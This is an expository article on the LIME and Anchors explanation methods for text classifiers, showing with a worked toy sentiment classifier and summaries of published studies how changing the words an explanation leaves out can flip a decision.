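# How changing the words that LIME and Anchors leave out can flip a text classifier's decision

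## Text classifiers, local explanations and the words they leave out

LIME and Anchors are methods for explaining why a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, put a particular text into its class. Each explanation consists of a few words from the text, but changing only the other words can flip the decision. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) tested Anchors on small sentiment classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, and found that no more than one explanation in eight guaranteed the same decision under every word replacement they allowed.

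A text classifier assigns a text one class from a fixed list. A spam filter chooses between two classes, and so does a sentiment classifier, a common test case in this research, which labels a film review or a tweet positive or negative. Usually the classifier computes a probability for each class and returns the most likely one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the model in the illustration gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18, so it returns "positive". A flip is a change in the returned class. With two classes, the probability can change a lot without causing a flip, as long as it stays on the same side of one half.

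Neural networks work on numbers, so a word embedding assigns each word in the vocabulary a list of numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. The coordinates are learned from text, and words that appear in similar contexts usually end up close together. Some embeddings use 300 numbers per word. La Malfa and colleagues used five, a compromise between accuracy and what they could still prove about the network. A text of 25 words then reaches the classifier as 125 numbers, which it turns into an answer using as many as 20,000 learned parameters, and nobody can find the reason for the answer by inspecting all these numbers.

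An explanation of a text classifier is local if it accounts for one decision on one text, and global if it describes the whole model. It is post-hoc if a separate method produces it after training. An intrinsic explanation instead comes from a model designed to make some of its own workings understandable. LIME and Anchors are both local and post-hoc. As Madsen and colleagues note, a post-hoc method cannot harm the model's performance, and it often works on models of any type. The standing criticism of post-hoc explanations is that they are separate from the model and may fail to match it.

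*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes words at random and estimates how much each one moves the classifier's probability. LIME is still popular ten years later, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes to its speed and its ability to work with any model. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a method of the same name as an improvement. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the decision the same in nearly all randomly altered copies of the text. Both methods leave words out by design. LIME explicitly caps the number of words it shows, because a reader could not make sense of hundreds of weighted words. The named words are those that an explanation lists, and the left-out words are all the others.

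### A classifier small enough to check by hand

In an invented example, a classifier gives every word a score and answers "positive" if the scores add up to more than 0 and "negative" otherwise. In the text "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", *superb* scores +3, *thin* scores −1 and every other word scores 0, so the sum is +2 and the answer is positive.

Three words have an allowed replacement. *Plot* may become *storyline*, which scores −2.5; *thin* may become *dreadful*, which scores −4; and *superb* may become *fine*, which scores +0.5.

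| Text | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the plot is thin but the acting is superb | 3 − 1 = +2 | positive |
| the **storyline** is thin but the acting is superb | 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 | negative |
| the plot is **dreadful** but the acting is superb | 3 − 4 = −1 | negative |
| the plot is thin but the acting is **fine** | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | negative |

Trained classifiers do learn scores like the −2.5 for *storyline*, a harmless word. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

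Researchers also test explainers on classifiers with a known rule, so that they can compare the explanations with the right answer. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) runs LIME and Anchors on rules such as "positive if the text contains *good*, or contains both *not* and *bad*". *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that, for classifiers that add up word scores, an exhaustive version of Anchors picks the words with the highest positive scores, after adjusting for how rare each word is. In the example, only *superb* has a positive score, so we take it as the explanation, with every other word left out.

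Replacing *plot* alone, or *thin* alone, flips the decision and keeps that explanation intact. This section is about changes of that kind. A separate literature covers changes that alter the explanation. The attacks in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) edit a text so that the explanation becomes very different while the predicted class stays the same, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes a search for meaning-preserving edits that do this to LIME's explanations.

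### What a reader may take the list to mean

Someone who sees only the word *superb* given as the explanation could reasonably draw any of three conclusions, each much stronger than the last: that the word influenced the decision, that it is usually enough for the decision, or that it is enough whatever the other words are.

*Superb* did influence the decision, because without it the sum is −1 and the answer is negative. LIME's output is a claim of this kind. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weights describe how the model behaves close to this one patient's record. They don't show whether the model would still predict flu from sneezing and headache if the rest of the record were different.

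Saying that *superb* is usually enough means that if we keep the word and vary the rest of the text at random, the answer nearly always stays positive. Anchors uses the same idea. Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a set of words that, when kept in place, leaves the decision unchanged with at least a chosen probability, which they set at 0.95. They call the probability that the decision stays the same the anchor's precision. It depends heavily on the perturbation distribution, which is the random recipe used to alter the text.

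With the invented classifier, the same explanation of the same text can have a precision of 100% or 25%, depending on the recipe for altering the text. If the recipe only deletes words, keeping *superb* in place leaves a sum of +2 or +3, depending on whether *thin* survives, so the precision is 100%. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call this property of *superb* deletion sufficiency and show that it is strictly weaker than sufficiency against other texts in general. If the recipe instead swaps *plot* for *storyline* in 1% of copies and, independently, *thin* for *dreadful* in 1% of copies, the answer stays positive in 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the copies, which still clears the 0.95 bar. If each swap happens half the time, the figure drops to 25%.

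Either swap alone refutes the claim that *superb* is enough whatever the other words are. Even a single copy in a million with a different prediction would refute it, though it would barely lower an anchor's precision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of input features that, when fixed at their actual values, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take.

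The "every" in this guarantee needs a limit, and definitions often restrict it to a neighbourhood of the original input, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. La Malfa and colleagues do so by fixing the length of the text and limiting the alternatives for each word. The resulting texts form the perturbation set. A set of named words is a robust explanation if every text in the perturbation set that keeps those words receives the same class as the original. In the example, three words with one alternative each make eight texts. Four of them keep *superb*, but only the original is classified as positive.

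The fixed length matters because, if texts can grow, even keeping every word of a text does not guarantee its class. Weinbauer and colleagues give the example of "great", a positive text contained in the negative text "not great". They also counted such cases in SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets with sentiment labels, and found that 21% of the items occur word for word inside another item with the opposite label. (The collection includes phrases cut out of longer sentences, which makes this kind of overlap common.) When the length is fixed, an explanation that names every word is always robust because nothing is left to change, but it is also useless.

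The wording around Anchors makes it easy to mistake "usually enough" for "always enough". The 2018 paper introduces an anchor as a rule such that changes to the rest of the input "do not matter", then says in the next sentence that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". The formal definition supports only the "almost" version. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, uses the stronger claim as its title, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never designed to give their guarantee. Their failure rates therefore measure how wrong a reader would be to assume that guarantee, not whether Anchors violates its own definition.

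### Replacements that keep the meaning and replacements that change it

The two swaps that flip the decision while *superb* stays in place affect the review differently. *Storyline* means the same as *plot*, so that swap leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film unchanged. The classifier has no good reason to change its decision, and the flip exposes a fault in it. A user who saw only the explanation *superb* would have no hint of that fault.

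*Dreadful* is a much harsher word than *thin*. A person could well read "the plot is dreadful but the acting is superb" as a negative review, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. The flip shows that the original answer also depended on the plot being no worse than thin, which the explanation left out.

Either swap shows that *superb* is not a robust explanation. The flip is a reason to distrust the classifier if the swap preserves the text's meaning, but it may only be a reason to want a longer explanation if the swap changes that meaning. Users cannot tell from a failure rate that counts both kinds of flip together which of these problems they have, or in what proportion.

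The two kinds are hard to separate automatically. An obvious way to generate replacements for a word is to take its nearest neighbours in the embedding, but these often include opposites. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five words closest to *expensive* in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, as *pricey*, *cheaper*, *costly*, *overpriced* and *inexpensive*. Two of these, *cheaper* and *inexpensive*, have the opposite meaning. This happens because embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in nearly identical contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ in a single word, with nothing in the surrounding text to mark *hot* and *cold*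 as opposites.

Mrkšić and colleagues corrected the embeddings afterwards. They took about 12,800 pairs of opposites and 31,800 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries, then moved the opposites apart and the synonyms closer together while otherwise changing the arrangement as little as possible. The nearest neighbours of *expensive* then became *costly*, *pricy*, *overpriced*, *pricey* and *afford*. This is a clear improvement, although *afford* cannot replace *expensive* in any sentence.

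La Malfa and colleagues instead trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which places words that indicate the same class close together. This presumably keeps apart many opposites, such as *superb* and *dreadful*. Neighbours still need not be synonyms, since two words can be equally positive and have nothing else in common. A replacement may well affect sentiment much as the original word did and still change what the sentence is about.

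## What LIME measures when it deletes words

LIME makes all its altered copies of a text by deleting words, never by inserting new ones. It therefore collects no data on what happens when a word is replaced, such as when *plot* becomes *storyline*.

### From deleted words to a list of weights

To keep explanations readable, Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to describe a text as a row of ones and zeros. Each distinct word in the original text has one entry, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original text is all ones.

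According to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2021), LIME's standard code makes each altered copy of a text with *d* distinct words by picking a number from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, and deleting that many distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word. By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies and records the probability the classifier gives the class for each one. It needs only these probabilities and no access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees.

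Copies that have lost only a few words count for more. The 2016 paper weights each copy *z* by its closeness to the original text *x*:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance, which here equals 1 − √(share of distinct words kept). This distance depends only on how many distinct words are missing, so deleting *the* moves a copy as far from the original as deleting *superb*.

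LIME then fits a linear model *g*, which gives each word a weight and predicts the classifier's output *f* by adding up the weights of the words present, plus a constant. It chooses *g* to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for copy z. The sum adds up the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by the closeness of its copy. Ω(g) is infinite if *g* uses more than K words and zero otherwise, which is how words come to be left out. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME takes a shortcut, and the code takes a different one from the paper. The settings below for the code come from Mardaoui and Garreau and from the documentation of the LIME package.

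| Step | 2016 paper | Code, by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25 |
| Choice of the K words | Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero | adding words one at a time if K is at most 6, otherwise taking the largest weights |
| Final weights | least squares | ridge regression, which shrinks all weights a little |

The user chooses K. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME's text explainer, shows ten words by default. The kernel width is harder to set. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their texts the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

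### The thin plot and the superb acting

The review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" has seven distinct words. This example uses the classifier's sum of word scores instead of the probability LIME normally works with, because the arithmetic is easier to follow. The table shows a few of the copies, with their weights under the default kernel.

| Copy | Sum | Closeness weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
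| the plot is thin but the acting is superb | +2 | 1 |
| the is thin but the acting is superb | +2 | 0.96 |
| the plot is but the acting is superb | +3 | 0.96 |
| the plot is thin but the acting is | −1 | 0.96 |
| the is the acting is superb | +3 | 0.62 |
| plot thin superb | +2 | 0.39 |

Each copy's sum is 3 if *superb* is present and 0 if it is not, minus 1 if *thin* is present. A linear model with weights of +3 for *superb*, −1 for *thin* and 0 for every other word therefore fits every copy exactly, and LIME returns those weights, shrunk very slightly. With K = 2, the explanation lists *superb* and *thin* and leaves out *plot*.

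The 0 for *plot* is correct because deleting *plot* never changes the sum. But replacing *plot* with *storyline* still flips the decision, even though both named words stay in place.

Sampling more copies would not help, because there are only 127 ways to delete words from this text and LIME will almost certainly try all of them in 5,000 draws. Suppose a second classifier differs from the first only in giving *storyline* a score of 0. The two classifiers agree on all 127 copies, so LIME explains them identically, yet the swap changes the decision of only one of them. Changing the kernel width or replacing the linear model with a more complex one cannot reveal this difference, because it is absent from the data.

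### Deleting a word and replacing it

In a classifier that adds up scores, deleting a word removes that word's score from the sum. Replacing it also adds the score of the new word, which can be anything. If LIME made its copies with the three allowed replacements instead of deletions, it would arrive at very different weights for the same decision:

| Word | Weight from deletion | Weight from replacement |
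| --- | --- | --- |
| plot | 0 | 0 − (−2.5) = +2.5 |
| thin | −1 | −1 − (−4) = +3 |
| superb | +3 | 3 − 0.5 = +2.5 |

The word *thin* counts against a positive decision when it is compared with no word, but it is the strongest evidence for one when it is compared with *dreadful*. Both columns describe the same classifier correctly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude more generally that no such method is free of assumptions. Each depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which altered inputs count as nearby.

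LIME leaves words out of a text by deleting them, and its developers intend the weights to predict how deletion will change the classifier's probability. In an example from an article included with the LIME code, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and LIME gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12. Removing both words should therefore leave a probability of about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

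Even if LIME replaced words instead of deleting them, its explanation would not guarantee the decision, because each weight would still be an average. Suppose *plot* had five allowed replacements, of which four scored 0 and only *storyline* scored −2.5. The weight of *plot* would drop to +0.5, which is small next to the other weights, but *storyline* would still flip the decision. The limit K also prevents a guarantee. The review starts at +2, and each of the three replacements in the table lowers the sum by at least 2.5, so each flips the decision on its own, and any list of two words leaves one of the three out.

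### What the mathematics guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau's paper was the first theoretical analysis of LIME for text. They prove that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, and that these values depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The number of copies their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default kernel width it includes a factor of more than 10⁶⁹. But in their experiments, 5,000 copies were enough to come close to the predicted values.

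With a very wide kernel, LIME counts all the word-deleted copies of a text equally. A word's weight then depends on how the classifier's average output over copies containing that word compares with the same average for the other words. The comparison covers thousands of copies, many of which are missing at least half their words.

Mardaoui and Garreau report a reassuring result for linear classifiers that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's weight for a word is roughly 1.36 times the product of the classifier's coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is not 1 because TF-IDF values are rescaled to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The invented classifier has no rescaling, and LIME recovers its scores exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau's derivation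 assumes a very wide kernel, but the formula agreed well with 100 runs at the default settings on a text of 29 distinct words.

They prove something similar for simple decision trees, such as a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains *food*, or contains both *about* and *everything*. LIME gives large weights to the words in the rule and weights near zero to the others. For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formulas give about 0.7 for *food* and 0.2 for each of the other two. But if a review contains all three words, deleting *about* alone has no effect, because *food* is enough. The 0.2 comes entirely from copies in which *food* is also deleted. So even for deletion, a weight is an average effect and can differ from the effect of deleting that one word from the original text.

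These results justify taking a large weight as a sign that the classifier uses the word, at least for models this simple, but not taking a zero weight as a sign that the word can be changed without flipping the decision. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the copies contain only words from the original text, so their proofs cover only deletion. Their analysis also omits the step that shortens the list to K words.

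### Short lists, interacting words and poor fits

Limiting the list to K words can leave out a word that matters even under deletion. With K = 1, LIME's explanation of the film review keeps *superb*, still at about +3, and drops *thin*, which had a weight of −1. The LIME package reports R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. Here R² falls from 1 to about 0.90, which many users would accept as a good fit.

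R² is still worth checking. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation of a classifier that is strongly non-linear even close to the text, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. A low value is a sign that the weights are unreliable, but a high value is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because LIME computes R² on the same kind of copies it used for fitting. With K = 2, the example has an R² of 1, and *storyline* still flips the decision.

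A linear model also gives each word a single weight, so it cannot represent how one word changes the effect of another. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to a neural sentiment classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives *not* a positive weight, which is reasonable because deleting it leaves "This movie is bad". But *not* does not have a positive influence in a sentence containing "not good". LIME's explanation of each sentence is accurate for that sentence, but it does not show which other sentences it applies to.

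This kind of interaction makes it especially risky to leave words out of an explanation. If an explanation of "This movie is not bad" listed only *not*, changing *bad* to *good* would keep *not* but reverse its effect, and the classifier would return "negative". LIME could not have learned this from its copies of the sentence, because none of them contains *good*.

### Copies that read like real text

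Deletion also produces text that hardly anyone would write. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond to such fragments in ways that have little to do with how it treats real sentences. The problem is most obvious when the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, because deleting words at random usually breaks the grammar.

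Instead of deleting words, LIME-LLM replaces them. For each copy of the text, it selects some words to keep, and a large language model writes new words in place of the others. In half of the copies, the new words are meant to preserve the predicted class, and in the other half they are meant to change it. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model much as LIME does, but uses 20 copies per text instead of 5,000.

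Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts, with classifiers based on the language model BERT. They measured how well each explanation agreed with the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for the label. Their main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested SHAP, another method that deletes subsets of words.

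| Task | LIME | SHAP | LIME-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM also scored higher than LIME on PR-AUC, a related measure that depends more on whether the top-ranked words are marked ones. The score rose from 0.366 to 0.425 on sentiment, from 0.234 to 0.485 on hate speech and from 0.210 to 0.457 on grammaticality.

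The comparison with LIME probably overstates the benefit of fluent copies. Two of LIME's ROC-AUC scores are well below guessing, while SHAP, which also deletes words, stays slightly above it on all three tasks, so something other than deletion must be lowering LIME's scores. Its settings may be part of the cause. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, which the LIME documentation lists for tabular data, not text. On grammaticality, LIME-LLM leads LIME by 0.343 but SHAP by only 0.054.

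Agreement with human annotators is also an uncertain guide to faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on "Posting" to put a newsgroup post in the atheism class would score lower, because no annotator would mark that word as a reason.

LIME-LLM comes close to testing left-out words. When the language model keeps some words and rewrites the others to change the class, the new text may well refute an explanation consisting of the kept words. But LIME-LLM generates this text before choosing which words to name, and uses the result only to estimate weights. Mihaila and colleagues never hold the words of a finished explanation fixed and change the rest.

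### Copies close to the decision boundary

Random sampling has another weakness, which is that the copies may all lie far from the point where the classifier changes its answer. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) searches for that point directly. It adds a little random noise to the input to get 150 nearby points. From each one, it looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, then for the smallest change that flips it back. Each resulting pair has one point on either side of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to these pairs.

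Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE only on tabular data and left text to future work. They used six datasets, on subjects such as credit, income and mushrooms, with three kinds of neural network for each. The best-fitting version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. They also measured how much the five most important features stayed the same after a small change to the input. On a scale where 1 means no change, the most stable version of ABLE averaged 0.932 and LIME 0.878.

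The gap in R² is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points came from within a small radius that they had picked partly because it gave the best fit, while LIME's came from its own, different sample. ABLE, which adds noise to the numbers in a table, would also have to be modified for text, because adding noise to a word's embedding usually gives a point that corresponds to no word.

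ABLE's search for flips may change every feature at once, including those the explanation later names. Neither of the two scores measures what happens when only the left-out features change. The search would be useful for testing an explanation if it kept the named features fixed.

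## What Anchors guarantees about the rest of the text

Anchors accepts a list of words if the classifier makes the same decision on at least 95% of the randomly altered copies of the text that keep those words. Changing the other words can still flip the decision, because up to 5% of those copies may be classified differently and because Anchors tests only the changes that its random procedure can make.

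### The rule and its two probabilities

An anchor is an if-then rule. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "if the text contains *not* and *bad*, predict positive". The rule applies only to texts that contain both words, which avoids the ambiguity of LIME's weight for *not*.

The formal definition that Ribeiro and colleagues give is weaker than their phrase "do not matter". Let x be the original text, f(x) its class, A the set of named words and D the perturbation distribution. The precision of A is

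prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A)

where D(z | A) is the distribution of altered copies that still contain every word in A. To count as an anchor, A needs a precision of at least τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. Trying every possible copy usually takes too long, so Anchors estimates the precision from a sample. A sample can mislead, so the full condition is

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

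with δ = 0.05 in the paper. The threshold τ limits how many copies may flip, while δ limits the risk that an unlucky sample lets through a rule whose true precision is below τ. At the paper's settings, a user can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the copies keep their class.

Many rules can meet this condition, including the useless one that names every word of the text. Among the rules that pass, Anchors prefers the one with the highest coverage:

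cov(A) = P(z contains every word in A), with z drawn from D

Adding a word to a rule can never raise its coverage, so the preference for higher coverage favors explanations with fewer words. If one rule never fails and a shorter rule with higher coverage fails on 4% of the copies, the definition selects the shorter one.

### How the search builds a rule

A text of 30 words has about a billion possible sets of named words, so Anchors builds its rule one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every copy. In each round, it forms candidate rules by adding one more word from the text, estimates their precision and keeps the best ones for the next round.

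Each estimate requires the classifier to label altered copies of the text. To limit how many are used on poor candidate rules, Anchors treats the choice of rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws one altered copy that keeps the rule's words. The result is 1 if the classifier's decision stays the same and 0 if it flips.

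The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on the precision of each candidate rule. At each step it draws one copy for the candidate with the highest average precision so far, and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the other candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first candidate's lower bound. If the first candidate's lower bound is then above τ, the rule is an anchor. If τ lies between its two bounds, Anchors draws more copies until τ falls outside them.

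A search that keeps only one candidate per round cannot undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round. The search returns the rule with the highest coverage among all those that pass.

Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation, but large models take longer. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for the sentiment decisions of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, against 32 seconds for a random forest. Most of that time goes into sampling. They reduced the average for Llama 3 to 59 seconds by reusing partial rules from similar texts, although the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words.

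In practice, the software often searches less thoroughly than the paper's version. Seldon's reference page *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* lists the following defaults for Alibi, a separate library that builds on the original code.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Allowed risk of a sampling error δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε when comparing candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
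| Candidates kept per round | 10 | 1 |
| When several rules could pass | returns the one with the highest coverage | stops at the first |

Yu and colleagues report a δ of 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. Either the figure is a misprint or their rules have a very weak guarantee.

### What takes the place of the left-out words

In the 2018 paper, Anchors replaces a left-out word with a random word of the same part of speech. It is more likely to choose words that are more similar to the original in the GloVe embedding. The resulting copies of the text have the same length as the original and read more or less like sentences. *Plot* could become *storyline* in such a copy, so Anchors can at least detect that this swap flips the decision. But close neighbours in GloVe include opposites, so some copies reverse the meaning.

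The released code instead replaces words with "UNK", a placeholder for an unknown word, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*. Their longer paper, *A Sea of Words*, proves that the code's sampling procedure is equivalent to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability 1/2. For a classifier that ignores words outside a fixed vocabulary, replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it.

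The default version of Anchors therefore has much the same blind spot as LIME, but LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word together, while Anchors decides independently whether to keep each occurrence. The default code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. When each word is kept with probability 1/2, the shortest rule also has the highest coverage, since a rule of k words has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ.

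According to *A Sea of Words*, the February 2023 release of Anchors did not include the Anchors paper's method of replacing words with similar ones. Its only alternative to UNK was to use replacements proposed by the language model BERT. In a test on 50 restaurant reviews, this option took ten times as long as UNK and produced longer anchors. If real words flip decisions more often than UNK does, the rule must hold more words in place, which could explain the longer anchors, but the test did not examine the cause.

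In January 2026, Alibi's reference page still listed UNK as the default replacement, with a replacement probability of 0.5. Alibi also offers a version of the paper's similarity recipe and a choice of three language models. In Seldon's example of the similarity recipe, each replacement comes from the 20 most similar words.

Even the similarity recipe leaves some words untested. By default, it never changes the word *be* or possessive pronouns such as *his*, according to Seldon's *text samplers*. An explanation can therefore leave these words out even though no copy varied them.

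### The film review with UNK

Suppose the invented classifier scores *superb* +3, *thin* −1 and UNK 0. If a copy of "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" keeps *superb*, its sum is +2 or +3. If *superb* is replaced by UNK, the sum is 0 or −1, and the answer is negative. The values for the empty rule and three of the one-word rules are then:

| Named words | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
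| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| *plot* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *thin* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *superb* | 1 | 1/2 |

The anchor is *superb*, and its precision is exactly 1. Each of the eight left-out words can be kept or replaced with UNK, which gives only 256 copies, and the classifier labels all of them positive. A program could prove the precision by checking every copy. But none of the copies contains *storyline*, a word that would flip the decision.

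Two anchors with perfect precision can contradict each other. Suppose a second review reads "the plot is dreadful but the acting is fine". With *dreadful* at −4 and *fine* at +0.5, the classifier returns "negative", and under UNK replacement the anchor is *dreadful*, again with a precision of 1. The sentence "the plot is dreadful but the acting is superb" satisfies both rules, but the *superb* rule predicts "positive" and the *dreadful* rule predicts "negative". The classifier returns "negative", so the *superb* rule is wrong for this sentence.

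Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can occur but consider them unlikely. They suggest warning the user and perhaps raising τ. No value of τ would help in this example, because both rules already have the highest possible precision. The rules conflict because each precision describes only copies of one review with some words replaced by UNK.

### One harmful replacement among twenty

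A recipe that substitutes real words can produce *storyline*, but the rule may still pass. Suppose the recipe replaces *superb* with *fine* half the time, unless the rule names *superb*. Independently, it keeps *plot* half the time and otherwise replaces it with one of 20 equally likely neighbours. Of these, only *storyline* flips the decision. All other words stay the same.

With *superb* in place, only *plot* varies. The probability of a flip is 1/2 × 1/20 = 0.025, so the rule has a precision of 0.975 and passes. The empty rule, which doesn't hold *superb* in place, has a precision of 1/2 × 0.975, or about 0.49, and fails.

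A rule that names both *superb* and *plot* would have a precision of 1, so it would guarantee the decision under this recipe. But its coverage is 1/4, against 1/2 for *superb* alone, so Anchors chooses the rule that names only *superb*, even though it sometimes fails.

The word *storyline* has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 100 copies that keep *superb*, so sampling error has little to do with this. Anchors would most likely have the counterexample in its sample and return the rule anyway, because a flip rate of 2.5% is within the allowance. Even if two of the 20 neighbours flipped the decision, the precision would be exactly 0.95 and the rule would still meet the threshold.

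The allowance can also cover many words. Suppose a rule leaves out ten words, and the recipe replaces each one half the time with a word from its own list of 100 neighbours. If each list contains one word that flips the decision whatever the rest of the text says, the precision is 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.951. The rule passes even though a single replacement in any of the ten places could flip the decision.

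The list of named words doesn't show these failures, but Alibi reveals some of them by also storing examples of copies that keep those words and receive a different class. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* explains a negative decision on a review that calls a film visually flashy and emotionally vapid. One copy that satisfies the anchor begins "UNK UNK flashy but narratively UNK" and is classified as positive.

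Anchors adds the missing word if the harmful replacement is common enough. If a third of the replacements of *plot* were *storyline*, the precision of *superb* would fall to about 0.83, and the search would have to continue. If the recipe made each of the three swaps in the running example half the time (*plot* to *storyline*, *thin* to *dreadful* and *superb* to *fine*), the only passing rule made up of those words would include all three. That rule is robust against these swaps. So whether the explanation mentions *plot* depends on how often the recipe chooses *storyline*, even though the classifier's response to *storyline* stays the same.

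### Why the rule may omit a word the classifier needs

Because of the 5% allowance, Anchors can leave a word out of its explanation even when the decision requires that word. *A Sea of Words* considers a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both *very* and *good*. For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly includes both words in its explanation.

But suppose the review contains *very* five times and *good* once. All five occurrences of *very* become UNK in 1 out of 32 copies, about 3%. A rule that names only *good* then has a precision of about 0.97 and passes, so Anchors returns the shorter explanation. With four occurrences, all of them become UNK in 1 out of 16 copies, about 6%, and the rule fails. In repeated runs of the released code, *very* usually disappeared from the anchor once it occurred a fifth time. Deleting all five occurrences would still always flip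 the decision.

Chance also influences which words the search selects. *A Sea of Words* tested this on three sets of reviews with logistic classifiers, which add up weighted word scores. For each review that the classifier labelled positive, it compared the anchor with the same number of the classifier's top-ranked words. It measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

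| Reviews | All positive decisions | Decisions with a probability below 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The match is worse when the classifier is confident. A confident decision flips only when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the test, and the code picks among them more or less at random. If the only important words in a review were two that scored +3 each, either one alone would be a perfect anchor under UNK replacement. The explanation would name one and leave out the other, which matters just as much.

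An anchor can also include a word that has no effect on the classifier's decision. In one experiment, the word *indie* had a coefficient of zero, yet it appeared in four of the ten most common anchors over 100 runs. An exhaustive search using the exact precision of every rule would never include such a word, which suggests that the shortcuts in Anchors' search are responsible.

### From a sample to every possible text

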